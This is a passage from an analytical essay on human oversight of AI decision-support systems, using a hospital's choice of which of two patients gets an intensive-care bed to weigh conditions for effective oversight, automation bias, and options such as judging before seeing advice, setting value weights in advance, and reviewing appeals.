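If a hospital does keep a person in charge, it can at least give that person a fair chance of doing the job. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, self-control, causal power and fitting intentions. For the doctor they would mean roughly this:

- Knowledge. The doctor has to know what the system can and can't do, and enough about A and B to notice when it has missed something, such as the hospital's mistake with B's drug.
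- Time and attention. Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control means that the overseer can choose an action and carry it through. A doctor at the end of a 20-hour shift may be unable to concentrate, and one with a few seconds to respond can't use what they know.
- Power to change the outcome. A "reject" button isn't enough if the porters are already moving A. Nor is a choice between options of which only one is sensible, as in the delivery-drone experiment.
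- Suitable motives. The doctor has to want to catch mistakes. If rejecting a recommendation means writing a report and accepting it doesn't, the doctor has a reason to accept it.

Motives can also conflict without anybody being lazy or malicious. A recruiter may have to both choose the best candidates and correct an unfair system. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the recruiter can't do both well.

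Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. On their account, someone who oversees a system effectively is morally responsible for the result and intends to do the job properly. The hospital can use this to check its own conduct. If it couldn't fairly blame the doctor for missing the drug error, because the error wasn't on the screen, it shouldn't have relied on the doctor to catch it.

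Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They also point out that oversight can have different aims. The least demanding is taking over when the system fails. Catching individual errors is harder, and having the person and the system do better together than either could alone is harder still. A hospital might reasonably ask its night staff only to take over when the system fails, provided it doesn't tell patients that staff and system together do better than either would alone.

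Much of the oversight needn't happen at the bedside. Gaube and colleagues propose that people other than the doctor monitor the system's overall record over days or weeks, retrain it when its performance slips, and check that it meets the rules. A doctor who sees a few cases a week might never notice that the system had started to underestimate the survival of older patients, but an analyst who looked at every case could. Someone has to do this work even if Moor is right and the override is removed.

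The four conditions don't guarantee better decisions. The people who looked for fake hotel reviews could reject the AI's answer and presumably wanted to be right, but most of them weren't good at spotting fakes. The European Union's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists the belief that people and machines work better together as a mistaken assumption about oversight.

Practice with feedback may help more than explanations. Walter describes an experiment in which people received advice from a biased algorithm. Explaining the algorithm helped more of them notice the bias, but their decisions got no better on average. Telling them how their past decisions had turned out helped more of them notice the bias and also improved their decisions. The hospital could give doctors similar feedback on forecasts by telling them which patients survived, but it couldn't tell them which patient should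 have had the bed.

### When there is no answer key

That difficulty affects nearly all of this evidence. Researchers can count how often a person made the machine's answer better or worse when the task has a correct answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake, which species of bird a picture shows, or whether a patient has cancer, which a biopsy can confirm. They can't do this when the standard is fuzzy, as in choosing between A and B.

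Suppose a system ranks patient A first for a bed because A would gain more years of life, but the doctor gives it to patient B because B needs it more. A researcher who scored the decision by years of life would record the override as harmful, while one who scored it by need would record it as a correction. The same data could therefore support Moor or his critics, depending on which measure the researcher chose.

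The problem also affects fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether we know what the unbiased decision would have been. A company that supplies hiring software may define fairness with a statistic, while European courts decide what counts as discrimination largely from the context. A recruiter who departs from the software's definition might be making a mistake or following the law. Without a settled standard of fairness, it is hard to prove that automation bias has affected a decision.

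So the studies of accuracy are evidence only about the parts of the choice that have a right answer, not about whether people or machines are better at choosing between the two patients. A hospital could test doctors on those parts. In some practice cases, it could record A's refusal of ventilation only in the nurse's notes and count how many doctors find it. It could also check whether the forecasts are accurate, and whether doctors who change them make them more accurate. If doctors do badly at changing forecasts, the argument from outcomes gives the hospital a good reason to stop them doing it, but it doesn't follow that they should lose the power to decide between the patients.

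### Four ways to use a person's judgement

Discussions of the final say often assume that the human decides after a ranking is already on the screen. The hospital has at least four options.

| What the person does | Main advantage | Main problem with one bed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges before seeing the advice | The ranking can't shape the first opinion | Takes time, and the doctor may still give way |
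| Approves the advice afterwards | Quick | The doctor may only look for reasons to agree |
| Sets the value weights in advance | Every patient faces the same rule | The rule may have no place for the drug error |
| Reviews appeals | Concentrates on disputed cases | The bed is already occupied |

Many researchers favour having people judge a case before they see the algorithm's advice. A person who sees a high risk score first tends to notice whatever supports it. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the result.

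But having people judge first doesn't always help. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports a test in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. People alone were wrong about 22% of the time. The error rate was about 20% when the AI marked the objects first and people checked them, and about 30% when people judged first and then reconsidered wherever the AI disagreed. (One of the paper's tables swaps these last two figures, but the detailed counts support the version given here.) The AI's own error rate was about 11%, though the researchers calculated that from a different measure of accuracy.

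People did worse after hearing from a more accurate adviser than they did alone, which is odd. They may have been bad at deciding when to give way, and they had only a few seconds to reconsider. A doctor would have minutes, and could ask a colleague. Still, the result suggests that a hospital that asks for the doctor's view first also needs a sensible way to settle disagreements. If the doctor chose B because of the drug error, and the system has no record of that error, the doctor should stick to B, or at least not give way just because the system reports high confidence.

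Most of the experiments tested having a person approve the system's recommendation afterwards, and most hospitals would probably end up with this arrangement without planning to. It works well if the doctor is better than the system or has information the system lacks. It is a poor way to find the drug error, because a doctor who sees A at the top of the list has no reason to ask why B is ill.

Setting the weights in advance separates the moral question from the forecast, which fits the finding that people and AI do better with different parts of a task. A committee could calmly decide how to weigh a year of life against a patient's need, and test its answer on a hundred imaginary pairs of patients. This would also give the hospital the settled process that Conitzer describes, which tired doctors couldn't change to favour a friend. But the committee has to foresee what will matter. If it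 never considered patients whom the hospital had harmed, the system would treat B like anyone else.

Conitzer recognises that letting people overrule such a system removes part of its benefit, since bias and favouritism can return through the exceptions. He suggests allowing an override only if a supermajority of human judges agree. That could work for a kidney exchange, which has time to consult them. At night in intensive care, the hospital might instead require two doctors to agree and write down their reason. The committee could then use those reasons to improve the rule.

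Appeals suit decisions that someone can still reverse, such as a refusal of housing. B's family could appeal, but the hospital would have to answer within minutes or else consider moving A out. Reviewing only appealed decisions also misses patients whose families don't know they can complain. Reviewing a sample of decisions, as Conitzer proposes, would find some of those cases and could help later patients even when it came too late for B.

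The hospital could combine these arrangements by having a committee set the weights, the system apply them in ordinary cases, and a doctor judge unusual cases before seeing the ranking. Someone would then have to notice which cases are unusual. The system can flag two patients whose totals are close, but not a drug error that nobody entered, so a member of staff would have to look at both patients before the ranking took effect.
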